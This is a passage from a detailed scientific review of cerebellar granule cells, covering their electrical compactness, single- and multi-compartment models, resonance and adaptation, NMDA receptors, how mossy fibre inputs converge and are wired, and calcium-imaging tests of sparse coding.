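Here *R*ₘ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane, *R*ᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid inside, and *d* is the diameter. Delvendahl and colleagues estimated an *R*ₘ of 1,420 Ω cm² and a diameter of 0.52 micrometres in mice, and took an *R*ᵢ of 100 Ω cm from earlier work. These values give

λ = √(1,420 × 0.000052 / 400) = 0.0136 cm, or 136 micrometres

An 18-micrometre dendrite, about the average reach that Han and colleagues measured, is therefore only 0.13 length constants long. A steady voltage in the cell body, or *soma*, falls by less than 1% by the end of such a dendrite.

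Steady voltages shrink more on the way from the claw to the soma than in the other direction. The core of the dendrite has a resistance of about 85 million ohms (85 MΩ). Current from the claw crosses this resistance before leaking out through the rest of the cell, which has a resistance of about 590 MΩ. The soma therefore receives 590/(590 + 85), or 87%, of a steady voltage at the claw. This loss hardly matters for a model. Every excitatory input arrives at the end of a dendrite and loses a similar share, so slightly smaller input weights have the same effect.

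Delvendahl and colleagues based their estimates on direct recordings from the dendrites, which are so thin that only 12 of more than 700 attempts succeeded. They injected current and measured the *input resistance*, the change in voltage per unit of current. It was 492 ± 37 MΩ at the soma and 578 ± 65 MΩ near the ends of the dendrites, which were not significantly different. A model with a spherical soma, four cylindrical dendrites and a thin axon reproduced both values. When they fitted the model to how quickly the membrane charges, instead of to input resistance, they got almost the same electrical length.

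Spontaneous synaptic potentials also had similar sizes and time courses at the two sites, but this is weaker evidence. Most of the potentials recorded in one dendrite probably came from the other three, so a 13% loss between claw and soma would have changed the average by only a few per cent. Two earlier studies of rats, which recorded only from the soma, estimated that the dendrites were even shorter electrically, at 0.04 and 0.05 length constants.

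The cell's small size also makes it very sensitive to small currents. In slices from young rats, Masoli, Tognolina and colleagues (2020) measured an average *capacitance* (the charge needed to change the voltage by one volt) of 3.1 picofarads and a membrane resistance of 1.1 billion ohms (1.1 GΩ), reported in *Parameter tuning differentiates granule cell subtypes enriching transmission properties*. With that resistance, a steady current of 10 picoamperes changes the voltage by about 11 millivolts. The resistance in living mice is similar, averaging 1.57 GΩ in *Multiple signals evoked by unisensory stimulation converge*. Currents of a few picoamperes, which would hardly affect a large neuron, can therefore change when a granule cell fires.

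### What extra compartments add

The most detailed models use most of their compartments for the axon. In *Axonal Na+ Channels Ensure Fast Spike Activation and Back-Propagation*, Diwakar, Magistretti and colleagues (2009) found that the sodium channels that produce spikes are concentrated in the axon, especially in the *hillock*, where the axon leaves the soma, and are almost absent from the soma and dendrites. In the group's model, synaptic potentials spread from the dendrites to the axon with little loss. The spike arose almost simultaneously along the whole ascending part of the axon and spread back into the soma and dendrites within 0.2 milliseconds, shrinking by up to 20 millivolts.

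A model with a single voltage cannot represent this difference between axon and soma, or show how a spike travels along the parallel fibre. *FHF-independent conduction of action potentials along the leak-resistant cerebellar granule cell axon* studies that conduction using a model with 56 segments for the ascending axon and 500 for the parallel fibre, in addition to the soma, hillock and four dendrites. But a network model usually needs only the spike's arrival time at each synapse, which a fixed delay can supply. Sudhakar and colleagues, for example, used a speed of 0.3 metres per second, at which a spike takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel one millimetre.

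An older model, described in *Synaptic integration in a model of cerebellar granule cells* (Gabbiani, Midtgaard and Knopfel, 1994), represents the dendrites in more detail. It divides the soma and four dendrites of a turtle granule cell into 13 compartments, with synapses at the far ends of the dendrites. The model fired at nearly the same rate when mossy fibres excited it as when the average synaptic current went directly into the cell, so passing the current through the dendrites had little effect on the firing rate.

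In the same model, a single mossy fibre firing steadily at more than 12 spikes a second was enough to make the cell fire, whereas Marr's recoding needs several active inputs. Constant inhibition shifted the cell's response towards higher input rates and, at low levels, made the cell more sensitive to whether two inputs arrived together. Whether a granule cell detects combinations of inputs therefore depends partly on inhibition, and a point neuron can represent that inhibition with a threshold.

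In *Single Neuron Optimization as a Basis for Accurate Biophysical Modeling* (2017), Masoli, Rizza and colleagues compared two granule cell models. One was a single spherical compartment. The other had a soma, four dendrites of one compartment each, an initial segment and an ascending axon. The models had nearly the same ion channels but described the sodium channels differently. A search algorithm adjusted the number of channels of each type until the models matched ten features of rat recordings, including spike width, firing rate and the delay before the first spike.

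Both versions reproduced the regular firing, with channel numbers close to the measured ones. They also showed slow oscillations near threshold, resonance and *inward rectification* (a fall in the cell's resistance at very negative voltages), although the algorithm had not used any of these as targets. The extra compartments helped to locate channels and predict how fast the spike travels along the axon, but the single sphere was enough to reproduce the firing recorded at the soma.

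### Bursting and resonance

Granule cells in slices respond best to slow rhythms. If an experimenter injects a current that rises and falls smoothly, the cell fires a burst of spikes near each peak, and the firing rate within bursts depends on the current's frequency. *Theta-frequency bursting and resonance in cerebellar granule cells* (D'Angelo and colleagues, 2001) reports that a current with an amplitude of 6 pA produced about 41 spikes a second within bursts at 0.6 cycles a second, 59 at 6 cycles and 46 at 10 cycles. Faster cycles produced at most one spike each. This preference for a middle frequency is called *resonance*, and the preferred range, about 3 to 12 cycles a second, is the *theta* band.

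Two effects can together produce a resonance. The membrane takes time to charge, so it responds poorly to fast changes. A slow potassium current opposes slow changes, because its channels have time to open as the voltage rises and let positive charge out. The cell therefore responds more strongly to changes of intermediate speed. D'Angelo and colleagues found that the slow potassium current was necessary for both resonance and bursting, and that a sodium current that stays on near threshold strengthened both. They ruled out a contribution from voltage differences along the dendrites because the cell is compact, and their one-compartment model reproduced the behaviour.

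In simulations from *Theta-Frequency Resonance at the Cerebellum Input Stage Improves Spike Timing*, the slow potassium current was larger when bursts repeated quickly, and a second potassium current was larger when they repeated slowly. Their sum was smallest at 5 to 7 bursts a second, where excitatory currents were also stronger. The net gain was only about 2 pA, enough to raise the voltage of a cell with a resistance of 1 GΩ by about 2 millivolts.

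### A model with two variables

Marín, Sáez-Lara and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Efficient Neuron Models With Realistic Firing Dynamics*, replaced the separate ion channels with an *adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire* model. It has one compartment and two variables, the voltage *V* and a slow current *w*:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g*(*V* − *E*) + *g*Δ exp[(*V* − *V*ₜ)/Δ] + *I* − *w*

τ d*w*/d*t* = *a*(*V* − *E*) − *w*

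The first term on the right of the first equation pulls the voltage back to its resting value, *E*. The exponential term starts a spike once the voltage passes the threshold *V*ₜ, and Δ sets how sharply the spike begins. *I* is the input current, *C* is the membrane's capacitance and *g* is its leak conductance. After each spike, the voltage returns to a fixed value and *w* changes by a fixed amount, *b*. Between spikes, *w* follows the voltage with a delay set by τ, much as the slow potassium current does.

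This one slow variable is enough to produce resonance. In the group's best overall fit, *C* is 2.8 picofarads, *g* is 0.25 nanosiemens (nS), *a* is 0.23 nS and τ is 619 milliseconds. Without the exponential term, the voltage change per unit of current at a frequency *f* is

|*Z*| = 1 / |*g* + 2π*ifC* + *a*/(1 + 2π*if*τ)|

where *i* is the square root of −1. This works out at 2.1 GΩ for a steady current, 3.9 GΩ at two to three cycles a second and 2.3 GΩ at 20 cycles. Once the model is firing, its preferred frequency is 8 to 12 cycles a second, close to that of real cells. The fitting procedure used only data on spikes, so nothing kept the two preferred frequencies together.

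Marín and colleagues also fitted the model to the steady-current responses used in the 2017 study. The table compares the results.

| Steady current | Firing rate per second: recorded | Channel-based models | Two-variable model | Delay to first spike: recorded | Channel-based models | Two-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pA | 30 | 13 | 19 | 32 ms | 71 ms | 15 ms |
| 16 pA | 45 | 57 | 45 | 19 ms | 8 ms | 9 ms |
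| 22 pA | 60 | 95 | 66 | 15 ms | 4 ms | 7 ms |

The two-variable model came closer to the recorded firing rates than the models with realistic channels. The comparison is not quite fair, because the channel-based models also had to match the shape of the spikes. The recorded rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 spikes a second at the highest current. But the table contains no evidence that leaving out the separate channels makes a model's firing rates less accurate.

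The simple model showed no inward rectification, which depends on a fast potassium current that it lacks. Marín and colleagues also found no set of parameters that fitted all the measurements well. When they fitted bursts and firing rates without the delays, the preferred frequency rose above the theta band and the bursts became unstable. They suspected that the model's two variables were too few. The data might also have contributed to the poor fit. *On the Use of a Multimodal Optimizer for Fitting Neuron Models* notes that the resonance measurements came from a single granule cell and the firing rates and delays from a population. One set of parameters might therefore have had to describe cells that differ.

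### Firing that slows down or speeds up

Until recently, most physiologists tested granule cells with currents lasting less than a second, and the cells fired steadily. Masoli and colleagues' 2020 study used two-second currents, because mossy fibres can discharge for that long. The firing rate changed by no more than about 20% during the first half second, but could change by more than 80% over two seconds. Of 63 cells, 42 slowed down (*adaptation*), 13 stayed steady and 8 sped up.

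The group built models with dendrites, soma, axon and parallel fibres, and fitted them only to the first half second of activity in a steadily firing cell. The models matched each other at first, then diverged, some staying steady and others slowing mildly or strongly. They all had the same types of channel but in different numbers, and the number of calcium channels explained most of the variation. More calcium channels made spikes larger, larger spikes opened more potassium channels, and the extra potassium current, about 8 pA between spikes, slowed the firing.

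One slow variable can produce this kind of adaptation. Suppose each spike adds 0.2 pA to a current that opposes firing and fades with a time constant of one second. If the cell kept firing 20 times a second, the current would build up to 0.2 × 20 × 1 = 4 pA. An injected current of 10 pA would then have the effect of only 6 pA, and the cell would fire more slowly.

None of the original models sped up, which suggested that a channel was missing. In a separate set of recordings, Masoli and colleagues found a delayed inward current in all 15 accelerating cells they tested and in none of 27 others. A drug that blocks the TRPM4 channel abolished the current in all nine cells that received it. TRPM4 opens when calcium builds up inside the cell, and models that included it sped up. But staining showed the protein in most granule cells, so its presence alone cannot explain why only one cell in eight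 speeds up.

The group describes four firing types: strongly adapting, mildly adapting, non-adapting and accelerating. The first three may form a continuous range. The clustering algorithm that separated them divides data into groups even when the data have no gaps, and adaptation in the models varied smoothly with the number of calcium channels. Acceleration is better supported as a separate type because it involves an extra current.

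These differences affect what a cell transmits. Strongly adapting cells responded little to mossy fibre stimulation at 20 pulses a second but did respond to a burst at 100, while the other types passed on both. The contrast arose partly because synapses onto the strongly adapting cells seemed to release transmitter less readily.

The models that showed adaptation and acceleration had many compartments, but the proposed mechanisms depend on how channels and calcium interact over time, not on the distances between them. A single compartment with slow variables should therefore be able to reproduce both behaviours. One slow variable could be enough for adaptation, and a delayed acceleration might need one or two more. The following table lists the models from most to least detailed.

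| Model | Compartments | Currents | Matched to | Missing or poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masoli and colleagues, 2020 (rat) | Dendrites, soma, hillock, initial segment, axon, parallel fibres | Sodium, potassium and calcium channels; TRPM4 in some versions | First 500 ms of firing in one steady cell | Acceleration, unless TRPM4 is added |
| Diwakar and colleagues, 2009 (rat) | Dendrites, soma, hillock, axon | Sodium channels almost only in the axon; potassium and calcium channels | Recorded currents and firing, by hand | Acceleration, since it has no TRPM4 |
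| Gabbiani and colleagues, 1994 (turtle) | 13, for soma and dendrites | Six types, all in the soma | Channel data from several preparations; its firing resembles turtle recordings | The slow potassium current found in rats; the axon |
| Masoli and colleagues, 2017 (rat), simpler version | 1 | Nine types and a leak | Ten features of firing at three currents | Firing rate rises too steeply with current |
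| D'Angelo and colleagues, 2001 (rat) | 1 | Several types, including the slow potassium current | Recorded firing, bursting and resonance, by hand | Spike travel along the axon; acceleration |
| Marín and colleagues, 2020 (rat) | 1 | Leak, spike term and one slow current | Bursts, firing rates and delays | Inward rectification; delays too short |

### NMDA receptors

The transmitter from mossy fibres, glutamate, opens two main kinds of receptor channel on granule cells. *AMPA receptors* open and close within milliseconds. *NMDA receptors* act more slowly, and magnesium ions block most of them while the cell is at rest. A rise in voltage drives the magnesium out and lets more current through. In Sudhakar and colleagues' model, the unblocked fraction at a voltage *V*, in millivolts, is

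1 / [1 + (1/1.77) exp(−*V*/22.4)]

The available fraction of the NMDA conductance is 7% at −70 millivolts, 16% at −50 and 23% at −40. The force driving current into the cell weakens over the same range, but the NMDA current still grows by about 80%. An excited cell therefore becomes easier to excite further, and the effect of one input depends on whether the others are active, which a fixed weighted sum cannot represent.

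In the turtle model, the slow NMDA current helped inputs that arrived at different times add up. After a first spike, two synaptic potentials could be further apart in time and still trigger another spike, but this effect faded over about 200 milliseconds. According to *The cerebellar Golgi cell and spatiotemporal organization of granular layer activity*, NMDA receptors strengthen this summation for inputs at 10 to 100 spikes a second. In Sudhakar and colleagues' network, the granule cells that fired first tended to keep firing because of their NMDA receptors.

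The effect may be smaller in adults, and much of the slow current may have another source. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* describes large, slow currents in the granule cells of moving mice. In a model adjusted to adult mice, where the NMDA response is a fifth as large as the AMPA response, NMDA receptors carried at most 0.4% of the excitatory current at −70 millivolts. The paper concludes that most of the slow current came from *spillover*, glutamate that drifts over from neighbouring release sites. But magnesium strongly blocks NMDA receptors at −70 millivolts, so they could contribute more near the firing threshold.

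One compartment is enough to model NMDA receptors, because their magnesium block depends on voltage and all the claws of a compact cell have nearly the same voltage. The model needs a slow variable for each synapse and one calculation of the block for the whole cell.

### Whether four dendrites can act separately

In some large neurons, a dendritic branch can act as a *subunit*. It combines many inputs, applies its own threshold and passes the result to the soma, so the whole neuron behaves more like a small network than a single threshold unit. A granule cell's dendrites could do this electrically only if the voltage in one rose well above the voltage in the others.

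The measurements suggest that the voltage difference between a claw and the soma is small. Masoli and colleagues recorded an average synaptic current of about 40 pA, which they attributed to roughly two synapses, or 20 pA each. A current of 20 pA through 85 MΩ raises the claw about 1.7 millivolts above the soma, while a cell at rest needs a rise of about 25 millivolts to fire. The shortage of sodium channels in the dendrites also makes local spikes unlikely, and none of the studies above reports an electrical event confined to one dendrite.

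The wiring gives a more general reason to expect a simple model to work. A granule cell dendrite usually receives a single mossy fibre, so it has no group of excitatory inputs to combine. Even if the dendrite transformed its input in a complicated way, an on-or-off input could produce only two results. The difference between them would act as an ordinary weight, and a cell with four such dendrites would still be a threshold unit. With graded inputs, the model would need a response curve for each dendrite, but it would still combine the results in one place.

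Inhibition is a possible exception, because Gilbert and Miall's theory relies on vetoes that act on one dendrite at a time. A purely electrical veto could not be so selective. Suppose inhibition opens a conductance of 1 nS at the end of one dendrite, in a cell with a resting conductance of 2 nS. For steady currents, this reduces the soma's response to an input by about 37% if the input is on the same dendrite, and by about 32% if it is on a different one. A selective veto would need another mechanism, such as reducing glutamate release from the mossy fibre terminal. Chemical signals such as calcium can also differ between claws that have the same voltage. A model can represent both effects with a variable for each synapse, without giving each dendrite its own voltage.

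A point neuron leaves out the fact that some granule cells' axons grow out of a dendrite instead of the soma. This was true of 5 of the 12 cells that Delvendahl and colleagues recorded from dendrites. An input on that dendrite is closer to where spikes start, but its advantage should be small, because a steady signal loses only about 13% between a claw and the soma. Giving that input a slightly larger weight would represent the advantage.

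All of this electrical evidence comes from animals, mainly young rats and mice, with some from turtles and cats, so the case for modelling a human granule cell as one compartment depends on its dendrites being similar. If human dendrites were twice as long but otherwise the same, the steady loss from claw to soma would rise from 13% to about 30%. Larger weights could still compensate, because the inputs would still arrive at the ends of the dendrites. The dendrites could act as separate subunits only if each received several excitatory inputs and either was much longer or thinner or had local channels strong enough to produce spikes.

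## Whether granule cells sample their inputs at random

The theories of Marr and Albus required mossy fibres from different sources to meet on single granule cells, and most later models assigned each cell's inputs at random. Researchers can test for convergence from different sources with tracing and recording, and can use electron microscopy to test whether a cell's inputs are a random sample of the mossy fibre terminals within its reach.

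### Inputs of different kinds on one cell

Huang, Sugino and colleagues (2013) carried out the largest search for convergence, in *Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells*. They used viruses in mice to colour mossy fibres from the pontine nuclei and from the external cuneate nucleus, which carries *proprioception* (the sense of the body's position and movement) from the forelimbs and upper trunk. A genetic label also marked a small, scattered set of granule cells, so annotators could follow each dendrite to the terminal in its claw. Of 5,997 granule cells with a proprioceptive input, 2,429 (40%) also had a pontine input. The true share is probably higher, because most cells also had inputs from unlabelled terminals.

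The mixing of pontine and proprioceptive input varied greatly between regions. In Crus II, the paraflocculus and the paramedian lobule, most granule cells with proprioceptive input also had pontine input. In Crus I, cells with both inputs lay beside cells with only one. In the medial *vermis*, the strip along the cerebellum's midline, few cells had both, even in a part where similar numbers of granule cells received each input.

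Purely random sampling across that part of the vermis would have produced many mixed cells. If proprioceptive and pontine sources each supplied only a tenth of the terminals and every cell drew four at random, 28% of the cells with a proprioceptive input would also have a pontine one. Mixed cells could be rare even if granule cells don't select their partners, because the two kinds of terminal may lie in separate patches, too far apart for one cell's dendrites to reach both.

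The convergence in the paramedian lobule could help control movement. Huang and colleagues found likely synapses from the forelimb area of the motor cortex on the pontine neurons that supply this lobule. Granule cells there could therefore combine a copy of a motor command with the sensation of the resulting movement, which would help the cerebellum predict a movement's consequences.

Anatomy cannot show whether both inputs affect a granule cell. Ishikawa, Shimuta and Häusser (2015), in *Multimodal sensory integration in single cerebellar granule cells in vivo*, recorded synaptic currents in anaesthetised rats while puffing air at the whiskers or face, playing noise and flashing lights. In Crus I and II, 60 of 133 granule cells responded to touch, 33 to sound and few to light, and 18 responded to more than one sense. In the dorsal paraflocculus, 26 of 30 cells responded to light and six responded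 to more than one sense. Some cells in each region responded to all three senses.

These numbers are close to what chance would produce. If responses to touch and sound were independent, about 15 of the 133 cells in Crus I and II would respond to both. The same calculation for all three senses predicts five multisensory cells in the paraflocculus. The comparison is rough because it pools cells from many places, but it gives no sign that granule cells receive mixed input more or less often than chance would predict.

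A cell can also respond to two senses because one mossy fibre already carries both. To test for this, Ishikawa and colleagues compared the first synaptic current that each sense evoked, since different synapses usually produce currents of different sizes. In one cell, sound evoked 16.6 picoamperes and touch evoked 8.6. The sizes differed significantly in 8 of 20 multisensory cells, which points to separate fibres. The other 12 could have received both senses through one fibre or through separate fibres.

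The group also counted spikes in four cells with separate fibres. Two fired more to the combined stimulus than the sum of their responses to touch and sound alone, as a threshold unit can when neither input alone is strong enough to make it fire. The other two fired less than the sum. Inhibition between the sensory pathways before they reach the granule cell may explain this, because the synaptic currents often added up to less than expected.

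### Why the recordings in cats looked different

Jörntell and Ekerot (2006), in *Properties of somatosensory synaptic integration in cerebellar granule cells in vivo*, recorded from cats and reached nearly the opposite view. They worked in the C3 zone, a strip of cerebellar cortex whose forelimb area they knew in detail. Ekerot and Jörntell (2008), in *Synaptic Integration in Cerebellar Granule Cells*, summarised the finding that the inputs to a single cell all carried the same type of sensation from the same patch of the body.

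A granule cell whose four inputs all carried the same signal would filter out noise. Suppose four fibres signal the same touch, and each is active with probability 0.9 during a touch and 0.1 otherwise. If their errors are independent, a cell that needs three active inputs responds to 95% of touches and gives a false alarm 0.4% of the time when there is no touch, compared with 90% and 10% for a single fibre. Jörntell and Ekerot accordingly proposed that granule cells are threshold elements that strengthen signals relative to noise, and rejected the idea that they separate patterns with a sparse code.

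*Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract* offers indirect support. A stimulus that should have caused only about three spikes in each mossy fibre made one group of granule cells fire at an average of 260 spikes a second. One would expect such strong firing if most or all of a cell's inputs came from the stimulated tract. However, the experimenters did not record from inside these cells, so they could not separate the inputs.

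The cats were *decerebrate*, meaning that surgery had disconnected the cerebrum. This interrupted the route from the neocortex through the pontine nuclei, the largest source of mossy fibres. The sensory responses in Ishikawa's rats probably depended on that route, since they took more than 10 milliseconds to arrive. The cat recordings also came from a single zone, and Huang's maps show that mixing differs between regions. The vermis itself is not uniform. *Disynaptic cerebrocerebellar pathways originating from multiple functionally distinct cortical areas* cites work on lobule VI of the vermis in which just over half of the granule cells responded to sensory or motor events, and most of those cells responded to more than one kind.

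So granule cells with mixed inputs are common in some regions, while in others most cells may receive inputs of only one kind. Inputs of one kind can also carry different signals. *Multiple signals evoked by unisensory stimulation converge onto cerebellar granule and Purkinje cells in mice* reports that stimulating a single sense can send several signals to the same granule cell.

### Different terminals can carry the same signal

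Even random wiring can produce redundant cells if neighbouring terminals carry related signals. At the densities that Billings and colleagues measured in rats, a sphere with a radius of 20 micrometres contains about 22 terminals and 64 granule cells. There are 7,315 ways to choose four of 22 terminals, so if each of the 64 cells drew its four at random, probably no two would have the same set.

Now suppose that the 22 terminals carry only six signals, in roughly equal shares. Only 126 mixtures are then possible, and about 30 pairs of cells would receive the same mixture. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues built such local correlations into their simulations for this reason, and still found that sparse wiring helped. Six is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many distinct signals a real neighbourhood contains.

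### Two wiring diagrams with opposite results

Two groups have compared reconstructed mouse tissue with random wiring. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues found that granule cells in the vermis share terminals more often than expected by chance (*Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, 2022), but Han and colleagues found less sharing than expected by chance in Crus I.

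| | Nguyen and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Lobule V of the vermis | Crus I, in the hemisphere |
| Animal | One male mouse, about 40 days old | One adult female mouse |
| Granule cells in the main test | 211 | 53 |
| Reconstructed granule cells per terminal | about 15 | 1.28 |
| Measure of sharing | Pairs with at least two terminals in common | Pairs with at least one terminal in common |
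| Result | More than random | Less than random |

The Nguyen group's 2021 preprint, *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*, describes how the group cut a block of tissue into 1,176 slices, imaged them, and used artificial neural networks to trace the cells and find the synapses. People then corrected the tracing. The best-covered part of the block contained 2,397 granule cells and 784 mossy fibre terminals.

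The most connected third of the terminals also contacted four times as many granule cells as the least connected third, and the number of cells per terminal had more extreme values than random wiring produced. There were only 20 instances of a granule cell receiving input from two terminals of the same fibre. That count may be too low, because the block was only about 50 micrometres thick, and two terminals in it might belong to one fibre that branches outside it.

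Han and colleagues used an antibody to label terminals containing VGluT1, a transporter that loads glutamate into vesicles. The label roughly indicates a terminal's origin, since mossy fibres from different sources differ in their transporters. The 53 complete granule cells contacted 109 terminals with VGluT1 and 57 without it.

They classed a cell as preferring one type of terminal if its share of that type exceeded 90% of the values from random wiring. Eleven cells preferred terminals with VGluT1, two preferred terminals without it, and 40 preferred neither. But up to 10% of randomly wired cells, or about five of the 53, would meet the criterion for each type by chance. Eleven is about twice that number, which suggests a modest overall bias towards terminals with VGluT1, but two is below it, so there is little evidence for a separate group that prefers the other type.

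### How the random model can decide the answer

Both groups defined chance using *null models*, which are simulated wiring diagrams that keep some features of the real tissue and randomise the rest. If the real wiring differs from a null model, this shows only that the features the model keeps cannot explain the wiring.

In their models, Nguyen and colleagues kept the position of every cell and terminal and the number of dendrites on each granule cell. In the main model, they connected each cell to terminals about one average dendrite length away. In a second, they drew the lengths from the measured range. In a third, they also drew the directions from the data, because the real dendrites reached further along one axis of the tissue than along the others. Dendrites that stretch the same way can make neighbouring cells share terminals without any selection, so a model that ignores direction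 can underestimate how much sharing occurs by chance.

None of these models preserved the observed number of granule cells connected to each terminal, so some of the extra sharing may arise because some terminals connect to more cells than others. If terminals in the top third were four times as likely to receive a dendrite as those in the bottom third, with the middle third halfway between, two cells drawing from the same pool would have about 24% more terminals in common than if all terminals were equally likely. They would share two terminals about 50% more often. The real effect would be smaller, since the random models also produce some unevenness. The uneven connections and the extra sharing that Nguyen and colleagues report could therefore still be partly the same departure from chance.

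Han and colleagues drew a sphere around each granule cell and connected the cell at random to terminals inside the sphere. The radius was the average dendritic reach in one model and the maximum in the other. They ran each model 1,000 times, and no run produced as little sharing as the real tissue.

The group's choice of terminals may explain much of this result. The models appear to have used only the 166 terminals that the 53 cells actually contacted. Each of these has at least one contact in the real data, but a random model that spreads 212 contacts over them leaves about 46 empty and puts more contacts on the rest. If position is ignored, two cells share a terminal in about 133 cases in such a model, whereas the group's averages imply about 52 such cases in the real data.

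The tissue must also have contained terminals that none of the 53 cells contacted. If about 410 terminals were available, 212 random contacts would reach about 166 of them, as in the real data, and two cells would share a terminal in about 54 cases, almost exactly the observed number. This calculation ignores distance, and neighbouring cells should share more terminals than distant ones, so the cells may still avoid sharing to some extent. But this avoidance could be much weaker than the published comparison suggests, or absent.

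The result of another of Han's tests also depended on the model. The test measured how often two terminals share a granule cell, compared with chance when each terminal keeps its recorded number of partners. When the model used the average reach as the radius, sharing in the real tissue did not differ from chance (*p* = 0.53). When it used each granule cell's own average reach, sharing was lower than chance (*p* = 0.009).

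The studies also used different measures of sharing, but this cannot explain the conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues found extra sharing whether they counted one, two or three common terminals. Han and colleagues suggest that the regions may really differ, which is plausible given Huang's maps. The evidence from the vermis is stronger because it covers more cells and most of each terminal's partners. However, each study used a single mouse, so the small *p*-values show only that the pattern is unlikely to be chance within that piece of tissue, and it may not hold across mice.

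### What structure could be for

Nguyen and colleagues think that shared inputs protect the cerebellum against noise. Granule cells that share inputs tend to respond alike, and a Purkinje cell that adds their outputs can average out errors that arise separately in each cell. Averaging would not remove an error in the mossy fibre itself, because all the cells that share the fibre would receive it.

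The group tested the real wiring in simulations. Half of the mossy fibres were active at a time, and each granule cell weighted its inputs equally and had a threshold that kept it active 30% of the time. Compared with random wiring, the real wiring gave higher dimensionality when the input patterns were very similar and lower dimensionality when they differed widely. When the inputs were graded firing rates instead of on-off signals, the real wiring gave lower dimensionality, so the higher dimensionality depends on how the mossy fibres encode their signals.

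Compared with random wiring, changes in activity were easier to detect at popular terminals and harder to detect at the least popular ones. The published paper describes the layer's overall loss of capacity as negligible, but some signals became substantially harder to detect.

Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, explain this kind of trade-off mathematically. Their theory starts from the layer's kernel, its measure of the similarity between inputs. If a component of a function has a weight of λ in the kernel, a reader learns it with a score of

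λ / (λ + κ)

where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The number κ falls as the reader sees more examples. If κ is 0.1, a component with a λ of 0.1 has a score of 0.5. Wiring that doubles λ raises the score to 0.67, and wiring that halves it lowers the score to 0.33.

Dorrell and Latham studied two kinds of structure. When cells connect more strongly to one input, functions that depend on that input become easier to learn. When inputs form groups, so that a cell connected to one member is likely to connect to the others, functions of the group's overall activity become easier to learn, and functions that depend on differences within the group become harder.

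In a group of two, for example, if the connection strengths to the members have a correlation of ρ, the wiring multiplies changes in their total activity by √(1 + ρ) and changes in the difference between them by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the total has about 1.7 times as much influence as the difference.

The calculations use only three inputs and allow negative connection weights, which mossy fibres do not have. A second version with sparse connections and only 10% of cells active gave broadly the same result. The evidence for groups comes from the fruit fly, where the structure develops without neural activity and so is probably innate. For the mouse, Dorrell and Latham rely on Nguyen's finding that some terminals are more popular than others. Nobody has yet shown that the popular terminals carry the signals a mouse most needs to learn from, so the structure could also be a by-product of how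 the tissue grows.

### Structured wiring and the cost of a single cell

A granule cell with structured inputs takes no more operations to simulate than one with random inputs, because only the sources of its inputs differ. In the simulations by Nguyen's group and by Dorrell and Latham, all the effects come from how simple units are connected. Jörntell and Ekerot's proposed noise filter is also a threshold unit, and it differs from Marr's codon detector only in the information its inputs carry.

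Structured wiring takes more memory to simulate than random wiring, because a program can regenerate random connections from a formula but has to store a particular wiring diagram. Specifying four out of 22 nearby terminals takes about 13 bits per granule cell, or roughly 110 gigabytes for 69 billion cells if human wiring resembles that of rodents. The number of operations per second stays the same unless the connections change. Nguyen and colleagues consider their findings compatible with learning at these synapses, but they mapped the wiring at only one moment, so they could not tell whether experience produced it.

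Granule cells that share two or three of their four terminals still respond differently whenever their remaining inputs differ, so the extra sharing in the vermis is not enough to justify merging several cells into one simulated unit to reduce computation. Merging would work only where different terminals carry nearly the same signal, and recordings of activity are needed to find out how common that is.

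## Whether granule cell activity is sparse and varied, and whether learning depends on it

Marr predicted a coding level below 5% in any 50 milliseconds, and Albus predicted 1% or less. To test these predictions, researchers need to record from many granule cells at once in an awake, moving animal. This became practical with *calcium indicators*, proteins that glow when calcium enters a cell, as it does when the cell fires. In *two-photon imaging*, a laser scans a thin plane of tissue, and a microscope can follow dozens or hundreds of granule cells through a small window in the skull.

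Two groups published such results from mice in 2017, and both found dense activity. *Cerebellar granule cells expand their talents* (Becker and Person, 2017) presented the results as the first tests of the classic theories. If the layer mostly repeats a few signals across many cells, it cannot separate patterns the way Marr and Albus proposed.

### Many cells with the same signal

Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, imaged granule cells in lobule VI of the vermis during eyeblink conditioning. Six mice learned that a flash of light or a weak puff on the whiskers came a quarter to nearly half a second before a puff at the eye. Lobule VI contributes to the learned blink, since silencing it with a drug in five other trained mice cut the share of trials with a learned blink from 81% to 39%.

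At first, the granule cells responded to the flash and to both kinds of puff. As the mice learned, most of the cells also acquired a signal related to the blink. Activity in 64% of the imaged cells rose and fell from trial to trial with the size of the eyelid movement. In the cells most strongly related to the blink, the signal began an average of 68 milliseconds before the eyelid moved, so it cannot come only from the sensation of blinking.

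The 64% figure covers only the cells that the group's software detected. The software found about 58 cells in an area where stained tissue contained 187, so it detected 31% of them. If none of the undetected cells carried the signal, the true share would be about a fifth of all granule cells, still four times Marr's limit.

The cells also repeated each other. To measure this, Giovannucci and colleagues took the correlation *r* between each cell's activity and the size of the learned blink, and converted it into bits of information:

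*I* = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)

They added up the bits from all the cells and divided the total by the bits in the best combined prediction. This ratio is 1 if every cell contributes something new. The median across the six mice was 12 (range 7 to 140).

Suppose that 100 cells each have a correlation of 0.4 with blink size, and that the combined prediction has a correlation of 0.8. Each cell then carries 0.126 bits and the combination 0.737, so the index is 17. With 200 such cells and an equally good combined prediction, the index would be 34. The index therefore grows with the number of cells imaged, as it did in the data. It also covers only blink size, and cells that carry the same information about blink size may differ in what else they encode.

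In the other 2017 experiment, *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, Wagner, Kim and colleagues trained mice to push a handle about 8 millimetres for sugar water, which arrived after a delay. Of 561 granule cells in six mice, 85% changed their activity during the task. Some fired during the push, some fell silent during it, and others were most active during the wait. The group classified 5.5% of the cells as responding more to the reward, 12.3% as responding more when an expected reward did not arrive, and 8.9% as active in anticipation of the reward. Over six days of training, some cells that had first responded to the reward began to respond before it.

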